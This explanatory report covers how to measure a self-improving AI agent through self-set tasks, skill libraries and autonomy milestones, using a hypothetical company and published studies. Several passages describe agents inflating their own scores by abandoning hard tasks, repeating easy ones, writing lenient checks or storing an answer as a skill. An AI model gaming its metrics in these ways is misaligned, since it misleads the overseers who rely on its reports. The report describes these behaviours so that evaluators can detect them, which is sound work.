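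A bigger gain on the month-6 tasks isn't proof of favouritism. In the example, the agent improved by 20 points on hard tasks and only 5 on easy ones, so a set with more hard tasks shows a bigger gain. The company can check by comparing the two versions on easy and hard tasks separately.

The company should also report margins of error for the gains. These can be wide because self-generated tasks often resemble each other, especially if the proposer is given its earlier tasks as examples, as in Absolute Zero. When calculating the margins, the company should group similar tasks, just as it would group predefined tasks that share a database.

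### Counting and rating the tasks

The company should store the proposals the agent abandoned as well as those it completed. Suppose the agent proposes 100 tasks, abandons 30 after a first look, completes the other 70 and passes 60 of them. Its success rate is 86% on the tasks it completed but 60% on all the tasks it proposed. Both figures can be useful, but the first will rise without any gain in ability if the agent learns to abandon tasks that look difficult.

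Repeated tasks can distort an agent's success rate. An agent might set itself 100 tasks, 41 of which are the same request to find duplicate customers. If it passes all 41 and 35 of the other 59, its raw success rate is 76%. Counting the repeated request once gives 36 passes out of 60, or 60%. The same task can be described in many ways, so evaluators need to compare what the tasks require as well as search for identical wording.

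Impossible tasks have the opposite effect. If one accepted task in five is impossible, even a perfect agent can't score above 80%. The company can ask for an example solution to each task, as Zhou and colleagues did, and a solution that passes a sound check proves that the task is possible. It is harder to prove that a task is impossible. If the company dropped every task the agent failed, it would remove the hard tasks along with the broken ones and push the rate towards 100%. It is safer to have a person or a different model inspect the unsolved tasks, and to report how many remain unresolved.

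Filtering can also change the mix of task difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by the length of the example solution. Their filters made solution lengths more uniform for tasks written by Llama-3.1-8B, but left the spread about the same for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. A small model probably can't write many long tasks that work, so the filters remove them. If the company's agent gets better at writing tasks between month 1 and month 6, more of its hard proposals will pass the filters, and its success rate may fall for that reason alone.

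Difficulty ratings should not come from the agent under test. If they are based on its success rate, the same task will be rated easier as the agent improves. Absolute Zero's reward is designed to shift with the agent's ability in this way, which is sensible for training but useless for comparing results from different months. The length of a task's example solution doesn't shift like this, but the proposer controls it and could pad the solution.

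One better way to measure task difficulty is to have people estimate how long each task would take them. Another is to run a fixed reference agent, built on a model with downloadable weights, on every task. If the reference agent passes 55% of the month-1 tasks and 75% of the month-6 tasks, the tasks have become easier, at least for that kind of agent. The company can then sort the tasks into difficulty bands and calculate what the success rate would be with the month-1 mix. Tasks that the reference agent always passes need a second, weaker reference agent, and tasks that it never passes need a stronger one.

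### Keeping the judge separate

An agent that misreads an instruction may misread it again when it judges the result. If it thinks "active customers" means anyone on the mailing list, it will produce the wrong report and then approve it. A second copy of the same model may well make the same mistake. Voyager's critic also made errors, and the PAE results suggest that training on such verdicts can fail to improve an agent.

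A check in code is less easily influenced by how the agent describes its work, but it doesn't help much if the agent can write a lenient one. The failure cases in Self-Challenging Agents are a safeguard that takes little effort to add. For the customer list, the company could require the check to reject an empty list, an untouched list and a list with one genuine customer missing. The company should choose at least some of these cases itself, because an agent that misunderstands the task could repeat the misunderstanding in its failure cases.

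For tasks that code can't judge, the company can use a different model as the judge and calibrate it against human judgments. It needs to recalibrate the judge whenever the tasks or the agent change, because a judge that rarely made mistakes about duplicate entries may do much worse on sales forecasts.

### Novelty and coverage

Even a carefully measured success rate won't show that the agent has spent six months on the same kind of task. The company can report two more figures to show this. Novelty is how many kinds of task the agent has proposed for the first time. Coverage is how many kinds of task, out of a fixed list, it has completed at least once in the period. The company could draw up a list of 20 kinds of data work, such as merging records, correcting dates and forecasting sales. Its report on the agent that learned nothing might then look like this:

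| Self-generated tasks (invented figures) | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 100 | 400 |
| Valid and distinct tasks | 60 | 80 |
| Success on that month's tasks | 65% | 85% |
| Success on the month-1 tasks | 65% | 65% |
| Kinds of task proposed for the first time | 12 | 1 |
| Coverage, out of 20 kinds | 11 | 7 |

The agent proposed four times as many tasks and passed a larger share of them, but it did no better on its old tasks and succeeded at fewer kinds of work. This drop in coverage is the clearest sign that it has limited itself to what it already does well.

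Neither figure is enough on its own. A proposer told to seek novelty can come up with tasks that nobody needs, such as sorting customers by the number of vowels in their names. Coverage is harder to inflate because people write the list, but the list, like any predefined test, will leave out kinds of work that nobody thought of. It helps to have a person read some of the tasks that fit no category, since the most interesting proposals may be among them.

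### METR's test of AI-designed evaluations

None of these checks measures whether a task was worth setting. Kinniment and colleagues tested something close to this in METR's update of November 2026, by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, but the scores had improved. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design could score near or just above that bar without METR's staff finding it useful.

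The test is stricter than the filters in Self-Challenging Agents. Those filters establish that a task is possible and that its check rejects a few wrong answers, but a pointless task can pass them all. METR's researchers had to judge whether an evaluation would be useful to people who measure AI systems professionally, and no program can yet check that.

Progress on such work is also hard to track. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, one of the five tasks used a dataset of conceptual arguments whose existing ratings can serve as an answer key. A newly invented evaluation has no answer key, so its score depends on the researchers who read it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Models went from well below METR's bar to about level with it in a year, so the finding that none of the designs was useful may not hold for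 long.

Self-generated tasks can still be useful. METR wanted evaluations of AI research ability, which few people can design well, while the company needs ordinary data jobs with clear answers. Broken or dull tasks also do less harm in training than in evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B nearly doubled its score after training on a set that still contained many of them.

For measurement, the company could treat the tasks the agent proposes as drafts. Each month the accountant could read a random sample, discard the pointless ones, correct unclear instructions and work out the right answers independently. The remaining tasks could join the predefined suite. The accountant should choose them without seeing which ones the agent passed, because otherwise the selection might favour the agent that proposed them.

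## Skill-library growth and whether stored skills help

Between month 1 and month 6, the number of skills stored by the company's agent grew from 12 to 140. As with Voyager, the count alone is weak evidence of learning, so the company also has to measure which skills the agent reuses and how well it performs without them.

### What a stored skill looks like

Each of Voyager's skills was a single program. Many agents now use a format from Anthropic in which a skill is a folder. The folder must contain a file of written instructions called SKILL.md, and may also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. A skill for writing revenue reports, for example, might have instructions for matching refunds to sales, a script that adds up each region's totals, and a blank spreadsheet. *SkillsBench* counts a folder as a skill only if it explains how to do a whole class of tasks, so the answer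 to one task doesn't qualify.

Skills are easy to produce in large numbers. In spring 2026, *SkillsBench* counted about two million in public repositories, online marketplaces and partner companies' collections. Of the 767,000 folders it could download, 60% contained only the instruction file, and the typical instruction file was about 1,200 tokens long.

A typical skill goes through these stages:

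1. The agent, or another model working with it, writes the skill. The agent in a system described by Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE-Autoskill*, does this when no existing skill is good enough.
2. The system tests the skill. MUSE-Autoskill runs any tests that come with the code and refuses to register the skill until they pass. A skill that consists only of text gets a weaker check, based on how the procedure worked in practice.
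3. The system decides whether to admit the skill. Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSkill*, keep a short list of the best versions of an agent. They try each new skill on questions set aside for the purpose, and once the list is full, the version with the new skill has to beat the weakest one on it.
4. The agent retrieves the skill for a later task. At first it sees only a name and a short description. If these look relevant, it reads the instructions, and it can run the scripts without reading their code.
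5. The agent revises or removes the skill. In a benchmark by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLFLOW*, the model writes an update after every task, which can add, rewrite or delete files.

A skill can pass its tests and still be wrong, because an agent that misunderstands the job may write the same mistake into both the script and the test.

### Measuring more than the number of skills

The number of skills is the easiest property of a library to measure. Several others say more about its value:

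| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Library size | Number of stored skills | Whether the agent uses them |
| Reuse rate | Share of skills the agent opens again on a later task, or share of trials in which it opens any skill | Whether the skills helped |
| Library lift | Success with the library minus success on the same tasks without it | Which skills made the difference |
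| Transfer | Library lift on tasks that played no part in building the library | Gains on familiar work |
| Retrieval accuracy | Share of the relevant skills that appear among the first k search results, known as recall@k | Whether the agent opens and follows them |
| Damage to mastered tasks | Success on those tasks before the library grew minus success on them afterwards | Gains on other tasks |

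The two versions of the reuse rate can differ widely. An agent that opens the same skill in every trial and ignores the other 139 reuses a skill in 100% of trials but reuses less than 1% of its library.

Library lift is a net figure, so a positive lift can include tasks that the library made worse. Suppose the library helps the agent succeed in 14 more trials on messy records but makes it fail 6 more on tidy ones, because a cleaning script deletes valid entries. Over 200 trials, the lift is 4 percentage points. The company would learn more by removing the cleaning script than by adding another skill, but it will only find the problem if it compares results task by task.

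A skill can also save time or money without changing the success rate, as Voyager's library mostly did, so it makes sense to record each trial's cost and length as well as its result.

### What had grown in the company's library

Suppose the company searches its transcripts for every time the agent opened a stored skill. Of the 140 skills, the agent never reused 84 after the task for which it wrote them. It reused 35 once and 21 more often. The company then runs the month-6 agent on the 50 predefined tasks with three different libraries, four trials per task:

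| Library (invented figures) | Successful trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 140 skills | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| No skills | 152 of 200 | 76% |
| The 21 skills reused more than once | 162 of 200 | 81% |

The library lift is 4 points. The agent scored 60% with its 12 skills in month 1 and has gained 20 points since then, so about 16 of those points can't come from the library. The company may have switched to a better model or scaffold, or the grader may have become more lenient.

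The library had grown almost twelvefold, but the agent never reopened most of the added scripts. Removing 119 skills did no visible harm. The agent scored one point higher with the remaining 21, but that is a difference of only two trials, too few for the company to conclude that the other skills were hurting performance.

Even the 4-point lift is uncertain, because a paired comparison still has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. This assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the agent's true success rates with and without the library, and the within-task correlation of 0.6 used earlier. For an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point lift, the company would need about 270 tasks with four trials each, or 145 with sixteen.

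An average over all tasks can also understate how much the skills help on the tasks they cover. If the library covers only 10 of the 50 tasks, and the whole gain comes from those, the gain on them is 8 trials in 40, or 20 percentage points. The company should decide which tasks are relevant before it looks at the results. It can't pick only the trials in which the agent opened a skill, because the agent may open skills more often when it is struggling.

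An unused skill may still be worth keeping. For example, a procedure for closing the annual accounts may be needed only once a year. The company can keep such skills in an archive, so they don't clutter the list the agent searches every day, and bring them back when a task requires them.

### Curated and self-written skills

The current edition of *SkillsBench* has 87 tasks, each with curated skills that people have reviewed. Eighteen combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task three times with these skills and three times without. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and the gain for each combination ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

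Skills helped most on tasks that required specialised knowledge. In one, the agent had to use river-flow data to find places at risk of flooding. Agents without skills invented their own statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 68.5% for agents given a skill that named the standard method and the software functions for it. On 13 tasks, skills lowered the success rate, by at most 7.4 percentage points. In some of these, the skill prescribed an elaborate procedure when a simpler one would have worked.

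The researchers also had three of the combinations write their own skills. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. The agent then attempted the task in a fresh session with the skills available.

| Model and scaffold | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% (−8.1) | 61.2% (+18.2) |
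| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% (−11.3) | 66.5% (+19.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% (−11.5) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

In earlier summaries of the benchmark, self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points. That figure comes from the February 2026 edition, which tested five combinations with older models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 84 tasks. The procedure was also different. The agent wrote down what it knew about the task and immediately began solving it, so it didn't have to find the skill or understand it without the context in which it was written. The change from −1.3 to about −10 therefore doesn't mean that newer models write worse skills.

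The content of the skills also can't easily explain all of the new losses. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini CLI transcripts that the researchers audited, the solving agent never opened or mentioned the skills. These transcripts may be unusual, because the researchers picked tasks with extreme results. If they are typical, something else about the procedure lowered the scores. Missing trials could account for 1 to 3 points at most.

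In the Claude Code runs, writing skills sometimes left too little room for the task. On one task the agent was still writing when the trial ended, although it had already produced a correct answer in a temporary folder while exploring. On another, the skill wrongly warned that a 3D scan was measured in millimetres. The solving agent followed it and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so that failure was partly the grader's.)

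The self-written skill with the clearest success listed the exact parts of a web page that needed fixing and the identifiers the test would check. This was not really a success, because the skill gave the answers for that one page and would have been little use on another.

The gains from curated skills are probably higher than most companies would see. Reviewers accepted only tasks that skills made much easier, and the skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, compared with 6.2 for skills in general. The benchmark also has no control condition with irrelevant text of the same length, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the skills' content.

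Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, and tasks with four or more gained 10.1. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained 0.7. This fits the idea that short, focused skills work better, but the tasks in each group were different. A proper test would compare the original skills with shortened versions on the same tasks.

### Libraries that grow over a series of tasks

*SkillsBench* tests skills on one task at a time, so it can't show whether a library improves with experience. Zhao and colleagues built *SkillFlow* to test this, using 166 office tasks in 20 series. Each series has eight or nine tasks that follow the same workflow with different material and get progressively harder.

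The agent starts each series with no skills. After each task, the model sees the transcript and a description of what the grader found missing or wrong, and it updates the library. The library is emptied before the next series. Across 11 models, this raised success by an average of 1.8 points over the same agents without skills, but the results varied widely:

| Model | Skills per series | Tasks in which it used a skill | Change in success |
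|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.05 | 46% | +8.4 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.5 | 33% | +6.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.55 | 73% | +6.0 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.5 | 67% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 5.45 | 12% | −0.6 points |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.1 | 85% | −6.0 points |

Neither the number of skills nor the reuse rate predicts which models benefited. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex each had about one skill per series, but Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 more tasks and GPT-5.3 Codex completed 10 fewer. GPT-5.3 Codex used a skill in 141 of the 146 tasks where it had one, the highest rate in the study, and also lost the most. Qwen-Coder-Next wrote the most skills and used them the least. A change of 0.6 points is a single task, so the small gains and losses could easily be due to chance.

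Zhao and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that nearly every model could write a skill, but some could not recognise and repair a bad one. A mistake in an early skill often carried over to the rest of the series. Some of the weaker models added a new skill for almost every task, so their libraries filled with overlapping instructions.

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the full history of its earlier tasks instead of skills. It succeeded 51.0% of the time, compared with 62.7% with no history and 71.1% with skills. More context alone therefore doesn't explain the gain from skills. However, a full history is much longer than a skill, and its length may have hurt performance, so this test doesn't replace a control that uses irrelevant text of the same length as the skill.

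The effect on cost was just as uneven. With skills, Claude Opus 4.5 spent 33% less per task and did slightly better, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent 46% more and completed the same share of tasks.

### Finding the right skill

In SkillFlow the agent chooses from a handful of skills for closely related tasks. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested what happens when an agent has to search a large collection. They gathered 34,198 public skills and ran three models on 84 tasks from *SkillsBench*, three times per task, making the skills harder to find or less suited to the task at each step:

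| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with orders to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, agent chooses which to load | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches a collection that includes the curated skills | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches a collection without the curated skills | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
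| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude's gain shrank from 20 points to 3, and the other two models ended up slightly below their scores without skills.

Agents had trouble using skills even when they didn't have to search for them. When Claude could choose which skills to load, it loaded all of a task's curated skills in only 49% of trials. After the researchers mixed in irrelevant skills, keeping the total at five, that share fell to 31% and Claude's success rate fell to 43.5%. An agent with 140 skills could easily have the same problem, even though its library is far smaller than one with 34,000.

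Search added its own errors. Even the best method placed only 65.5% of the relevant skills among the first five results. It let Claude write several queries, combine keyword search with search by meaning, and look through the results. A single search by meaning found 47.0%, and Claude found 26.6% with keyword search alone.

Loading a skill doesn't guarantee a benefit either. Kimi loaded at least one curated skill in 86% of trials, compared with 62% for Claude, but forcing Kimi to load all of them made no difference to its success rate.

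Liu and colleagues found a more encouraging result on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where nobody had written skills for the tasks. Retrieved skills raised Claude's success rate from 57.7% to 61.4%. The rate reached 65.5% when Claude first attempted the task, without being told whether it had succeeded, and then rewrote the retrieved skills to suit the task before trying again. But only this version of the agent had a practice attempt. A fair test would also give the agent without skills a practice attempt and let it keep notes.

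### Forgetting as the library expands

An agent that solves a task with 20 skills in its library may fail it with 100 because it picks the wrong skill. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) test for this in *EVOHARNESSBENCH*. They moved 42 procedures from the instructions of existing benchmarks into skills and released these in stages, starting with the most widely needed. At each stage they retested the agent on earlier tasks. The model and the tasks stayed the same, so a lower score had to come from the larger library or from chance.

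The paper's main result is that performance on earlier tasks fell by 13.8% in relative terms as the skill library expanded. For an agent that succeeds 19% of the time, that would be a drop of less than 3 percentage points.

In another comparison from the study, giving GPT-5 in the Codex scaffold the whole skill library instead of only the skills relevant to the task hardly changed its score. It scored 18.9% either way on 148 business-software tasks. On a second set of 68 tasks, it scored 7.4% with the relevant skills and 8.3% with the whole library.

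The likely reason is that agents built on GPT-5 opened almost none of the skills. A bigger library has little effect, good or bad, on an agent that ignores it. Given only the relevant skills, Codex with the newer GPT-5.5 opened 82% of them and Claude Code opened 15%. Models that rely more on their skills may therefore show more forgetting, more benefit, or both.

Ke and colleagues also tested methods for agents to learn new skills from experience. The best method reached 23.6% when the model learned from all the tasks together and 22.1% when it learned in stages. The lower score for staged learning is consistent with SkillFlow's finding that early mistakes persist, but a gap of 1.5 percentage points is weak evidence.

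The company can test for forgetting by running its regression suite before and after adding a batch of skills, with everything else unchanged. If the agent fails more often afterwards, the company can remove half of the new skills, rerun the suite, and keep halving until it finds the skills responsible.

### Studies in which self-built skills helped

In *EvoSkill*, one model examines questions the agent answered wrongly, along with the correct answers, and proposes a new skill or a change to an existing one, which a second model then writes. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 and tested the finished library on questions not used to build it.

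On OfficeQA, a set of 246 questions about US Treasury documents, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 67.9%. The agent had previously read the wrong cell of a table, and one of the new skills made it check that it had the right one. On SealQA, where web searches return conflicting or misleading results, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 38.7%.

These gains are somewhat uncertain. The best OfficeQA result came from merging the skills of several runs, while the individual runs gained 2.8 to 5.2 points. Alzubi and colleagues tested each OfficeQA version only once. They used just 17 questions to decide which skills to keep, so one lucky answer could raise a score on those questions by almost 6 points.

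The researchers then took a skill from SealQA, an instruction to keep searching before settling on an answer, and used it unchanged on 128 questions from another web-search benchmark, BrowseComp. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 48.8%, a gain of about seven questions. If the agent attempted each question once, that gain would be significant under McNemar's test only if the agent, when using the skill, missed no more than one question it had answered correctly without it. The result is promising, but it isn't firm evidence of transfer.

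Lin and colleagues report a gain from self-written skills on 75 tasks from *SkillsBench*, where such skills had previously done badly. With GPT-5.5, their agent scored 46.95% without skills, 53.42% with skills it had created, and 59.67% with human-written ones, so its own skills raised its score about half as much as the human ones did. On the tasks it successfully covered with its own skills, it scored 85.2% with those skills and 81.2% with human ones, but that comparison leaves out the tasks where it failed to produce a useful skill.

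Another agent, Hermes, scored 51.90% with the skills from MUSE-Autoskill and 48.02% with the human-written ones. This suggests that the skills are useful beyond the agent that created them. The evidence of transfer would be stronger if the skills came from different tasks than those used to score the agents.

The biggest gains come from robot tasks. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents control a simulated robot arm on the ten tasks of the LIBERO-10 benchmark. After solving a task, the agent saved written advice and code as a skill. The researchers then tested it on four random versions of each task, none of which it had used to build the skill. In the main test, the agent could choose up to three skills, including ones from other tasks.

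| Model | Success on first attempt, without and with skills | Average time, without and with skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% → 97.5% | 18.5 → 17.1 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.5% → 52.5% | 94.5 → 35.9 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.0% → 97.5% | 34.8 → 12.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.0% → 80.0% | 80.9 → 22.3 minutes |

Agents could reset the scene and try again for up to four hours, and with enough time three of the four models solved nearly everything even without skills. For those three, skills mostly reduced the time and number of attempts they needed. But building a skill also takes time. If it takes as long as an average run without skills, the skill makes up that time the second time Claude Opus 5 uses it, but only the fourteenth time GPT-6 Astra does.

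Skills also worked for a model that hadn't written them. Kimi K3 succeeded on its first attempt 12% of the time on its own and 42% to 66% of the time with a skill from one of the other models. On real robots, GPT-6 Astra's success rose from 91.7% to 100% on easy tasks and from 80.0% to 88.3% on hard ones, a gain of five trials in 60 in each group.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what the skill writer could learn from, when it wrote the skill, and how closely the test resembled the tasks the skill was based on. *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps to compare these explanations. In it, six models used five methods to write skills from software projects and long documents. A different model, MiniMax-2.5, then used the skills on 187 tasks, with three attempts at each.

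| Study | Feedback for the writer | When it wrote the skill | Test tasks | Effect of self-built skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SkillsBench* | None from the grader | Before anyone attempted the task | The same task | −8.1 to −11.5 points |
| Zhou and colleagues | No tests or correct answers | Before the attempt, usually with the task in view | Tasks based on the same documents or code | −3.0 to +1.6 points |
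| Zhao and colleagues | The grader's list of errors | After each task | Later tasks with the same workflow | −6.0 to +8.4 points |
| Alzubi and colleagues | Correct answers | After failures | Other questions from the same benchmark | +7.3 and +12.1 points |
| Xie and colleagues | Results of the robot's actions | After solving the task | New versions of the same tasks | +12.5 to +25.0 points on the first attempt |

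Feedback fits this pattern best, since skill writers were told whether their procedures worked in the two most successful studies but not in the two with poor results. Zhou and colleagues tested EvoSkill's method without access to tests or correct answers. With the resulting skills, the agent completed 10.8% of software-project tasks and 23.2% of document tasks, compared with 13.8% and 23.4% without skills. These differences are within the margin of error, but the large gains from the original study did not recur. The lack of feedback is the obvious explanation, although the tasks and the model using the skills also differed.

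But feedback alone isn't enough. Every model in SkillFlow received the grader's list of errors, yet only six of the 11 improved. EvoSkill also tested new skills on separate questions before keeping them, while SkillFlow let the model change the library after each task without this testing. Feedback may therefore help as much by keeping bad skills out as by improving good ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to write skills after the task is known. Zhou and colleagues compared skills written before and after that point, using two of the writer models. Agents tended to do worse with the earlier skills, and sometimes worse than with no skills at all, because the writer had to guess which procedures would matter. But in *SkillsBench* the writer knew the exact task and the agent still did badly. Perhaps the writer needs to attempt the task as well as read it before writing the skill.

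Liu and colleagues let the agent try the task before rewriting its skills. When the collection included the curated skills, this raised Claude's success rate from 40.1% to 48.2% but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. Without the curated skills, Claude's success rate stayed at about 38%. None of the agents saw the grader's verdict on the practice attempt, so a model that misjudged its own work could make its skills worse.

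Similarity between tasks matters for robots. Xie and colleagues also gave agents a single skill, taken from a different task. GPT-5.6 Sol's first-attempt success rose from 30% to 44%, while Claude Opus 5's fell from 60% to 56%, though both worked faster. Adding skills from other tasks to one from the same task raised Claude Opus 5's success from 67.5% to 80.0% but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 67.5% to 52.5%. Similarity can't fully explain whether stored skills help, because SkillFlow's tasks were similar by design and some agents still got worse.

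The best-supported view is that self-built skills help when they come from real attempts, when something outside the agent shows what went wrong, and when the next task is much like the last. No study has varied these conditions one at a time. The company's agent meets some of them, since it writes skills after finishing a job and its reports follow the same pattern every quarter. But on the tasks it sets itself, it may be the only judge of whether the job went well.

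### Controls for measuring a library

The company can learn most of what it needs by running the month-6 agent with different libraries while keeping the model, scaffold, tasks and time limits the same. Every trial starts from a fresh copy of its library.

| Library in the test | What a comparison with the full library measures |
|---|---|
| Empty | The lift from the whole library |
| Frozen at the 12 skills from month 1 | The value of everything added since |
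| 140 irrelevant skills of equal length | The value of the content, as opposed to having a library of that size |
| Only the 21 skills in regular use | Whether the other 119 help or get in the way |

Testing the agent with its month-1 library shows more directly whether library growth helped than testing it with an empty library. If the month-6 agent scores 79% with its original 12 skills and 80% with all 140, the 128 skills added since month 1 raised its score by only one percentage point.

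Irrelevant skills should match the real ones in number, length and format, but describe work the company never does, such as editing videos. An agent that sees only their descriptions probably won't open them, so these runs test whether a crowded list makes it harder to choose, but not the effect of reading the extra text. To test that effect, the company needs another pair of runs, one in which the agent has to load the relevant skills and one in which it has to load irrelevant skills of the same length.

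Suppose the agent scores 76% with an empty library, 73% with irrelevant skills and 80% with the real ones. Adding irrelevant skills then lowers the score by 3 points, and replacing them with the real ones raises it by 7. If the agent instead scored 79% with irrelevant skills, 3 of the 4 points gained over the empty library would not depend on the skills' content. The agent might, for instance, plan more carefully whenever it has a list of procedures to look through.

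New tasks have to stay hidden from the agent until the library is frozen, or the agent may save an answer as a skill, as it did with the web page in *SkillsBench*. The company could freeze the library at the end of June and test it on reports that clients request in July. It should give separate results for routine reports with new data and for kinds of report the agent has never prepared. The robot study tested transfer within a familiar kind of task by leaving out the version on which the agent had built its skill. EvoSkill was tested on BrowseComp in an attempt to measure transfer to a new kind of task.

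The agent without skills should also get the same opportunities as the agent with them. If building the library included two practice attempts at each kind of report, the comparison agent should get two as well, with its ordinary notes but no library. Otherwise the company might credit the library with improvements that came from practice.

The company could test which way of writing skills works by building four libraries from the same past jobs. For two libraries, the agent would write skills before attempting each job, and for the other two it would write them afterward. Within each pair, the agent would see the accountant's corrections when writing only one of the libraries. Testing all four on the July reports would separate the effect of timing from that of feedback. Sorting the reports by how closely they resemble the past jobs would show how far the skills carry over to less similar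 work.

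## Does a success-rate milestone show readiness for more autonomy?

Suppose the company's owner decided in month 1 that once the agent passed 80% of trials on the predefined tasks, it could email its sales reports to clients without anyone reading them first. The 80% is a milestone, a success rate at which the company will change how it uses the agent. The agent reaches it in month 6. To judge whether this justifies the change, the owner first has to be clear about what the agent would be free to do.

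### Levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent may do without a person approving or checking its actions. Engineers have graded machines by autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the car industry has a similar scale for automated driving.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. The last column applies them to the invented agent.

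| Level | User's role | How the company would produce a sales report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The accountant plans and writes the report and asks the agent for help with single steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | The accountant and the agent share the work, and either can take over a part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, asks the accountant for advice and revises the report on request |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work and needs a person only to sign off the report or remove an obstacle |
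| 5 | Observer | The agent prepares and sends the report, and people can only read the log or switch the agent off |

The agent is now at level 4 because a person signs off on every report. Sending reports unread would move it to level 5, or close to it.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a strong agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on simple, well-defined jobs. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes permission to take part in an action from freedom to carry it out alone. At its level A2, the agent may act only after a person approves, and at A3 it may act alone within set limits. The company could set a level for each kind of action, such as A3 for emailing routine reports and A2 for changing customer records.

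Feng and colleagues also propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation." The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate on all the main tasks, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a standby user offers more help in each round until the agent reaches that rate. Although the threshold is a success rate, the evaluation measures how little help an agent needs to finish its tasks, and an agent that needs no help may still need supervision.

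### The case for acting on a milestone

People earn responsibility through a track record. A manager checks every report from a new bookkeeper for the first few months, then only some of them, then none. No manager asks for proof that the bookkeeper will never make a serious mistake, so it seems unreasonable to require that proof for an agent. The evidence for an agent can even be better, because the company can have it prepare 200 test reports overnight and read a full record of how it prepared each one.

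Waiting also costs money. Let c be the cost of checking one report, e the share of reports with an error, d the share of those errors that the reader catches, and L the loss when a faulty report reaches a client. Dropping the check saves c per report and adds an average loss of e × d × L, so it pays if

e < c / (dL).

Suppose a check costs $10, the reviewer catches 90% of errors, and each faulty report that gets through costs the company $200. Checking then saves money only if more than 5.6% of reports are wrong. For an internal dashboard, where a mistake costs only $20, the threshold rises to 56%. An agent that fails 20% of the time is therefore good enough to update the dashboard unchecked, but not to email reports to clients unchecked.

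The value of a check also depends on how many errors the reader catches. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers who lose interest will start rubber-stamping. If the company's reader catches only 30% of errors after months of mostly good reports, the limit for client reports rises from 5.6% to 17%. The company could then drop the check, but improving it might be wiser.

Some evidence suggests that people give agents less freedom than the agents could use well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each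 new model, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious projects played a part. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Anthropic calls the unused capacity a "deployment overhang". In its data, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They were watching for trouble rather than approving every step. These users were still present while the agent worked, mostly on software, so their experience supports lighter supervision better than it supports sending reports that nobody reads.

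The owner's argument, then, is that the agent passes 80% of its tests, that this is good enough, and that the company should therefore stop checking. The cost formula already shows that 80% is too low for client reports at these prices. But a higher milestone, such as 95%, would still rest on five premises:

1. The measured rate is accurate.
2. The tasks resemble the work to come.
3. The company can tolerate the failures.
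4. The agent behaves the same when nobody supervises it.
5. Wider permissions do not change the work.

### Accuracy of the rate

In the earlier examples, a lenient grader turned a true rate of 67% into a reported 80%, and copied reports inflated the rate by 10 points. Even with perfect grading, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's 80% success rate extends down to about 71%.

A milestone makes these errors less likely to cancel out, because once the owner announces a target, the staff have a reason to investigate failed trials that look unfair but little reason to investigate passes. The accountant can counter this by regrading a random sample of the passing reports. The company should then compare the milestone with the lower end of the interval rather than with the rate itself.

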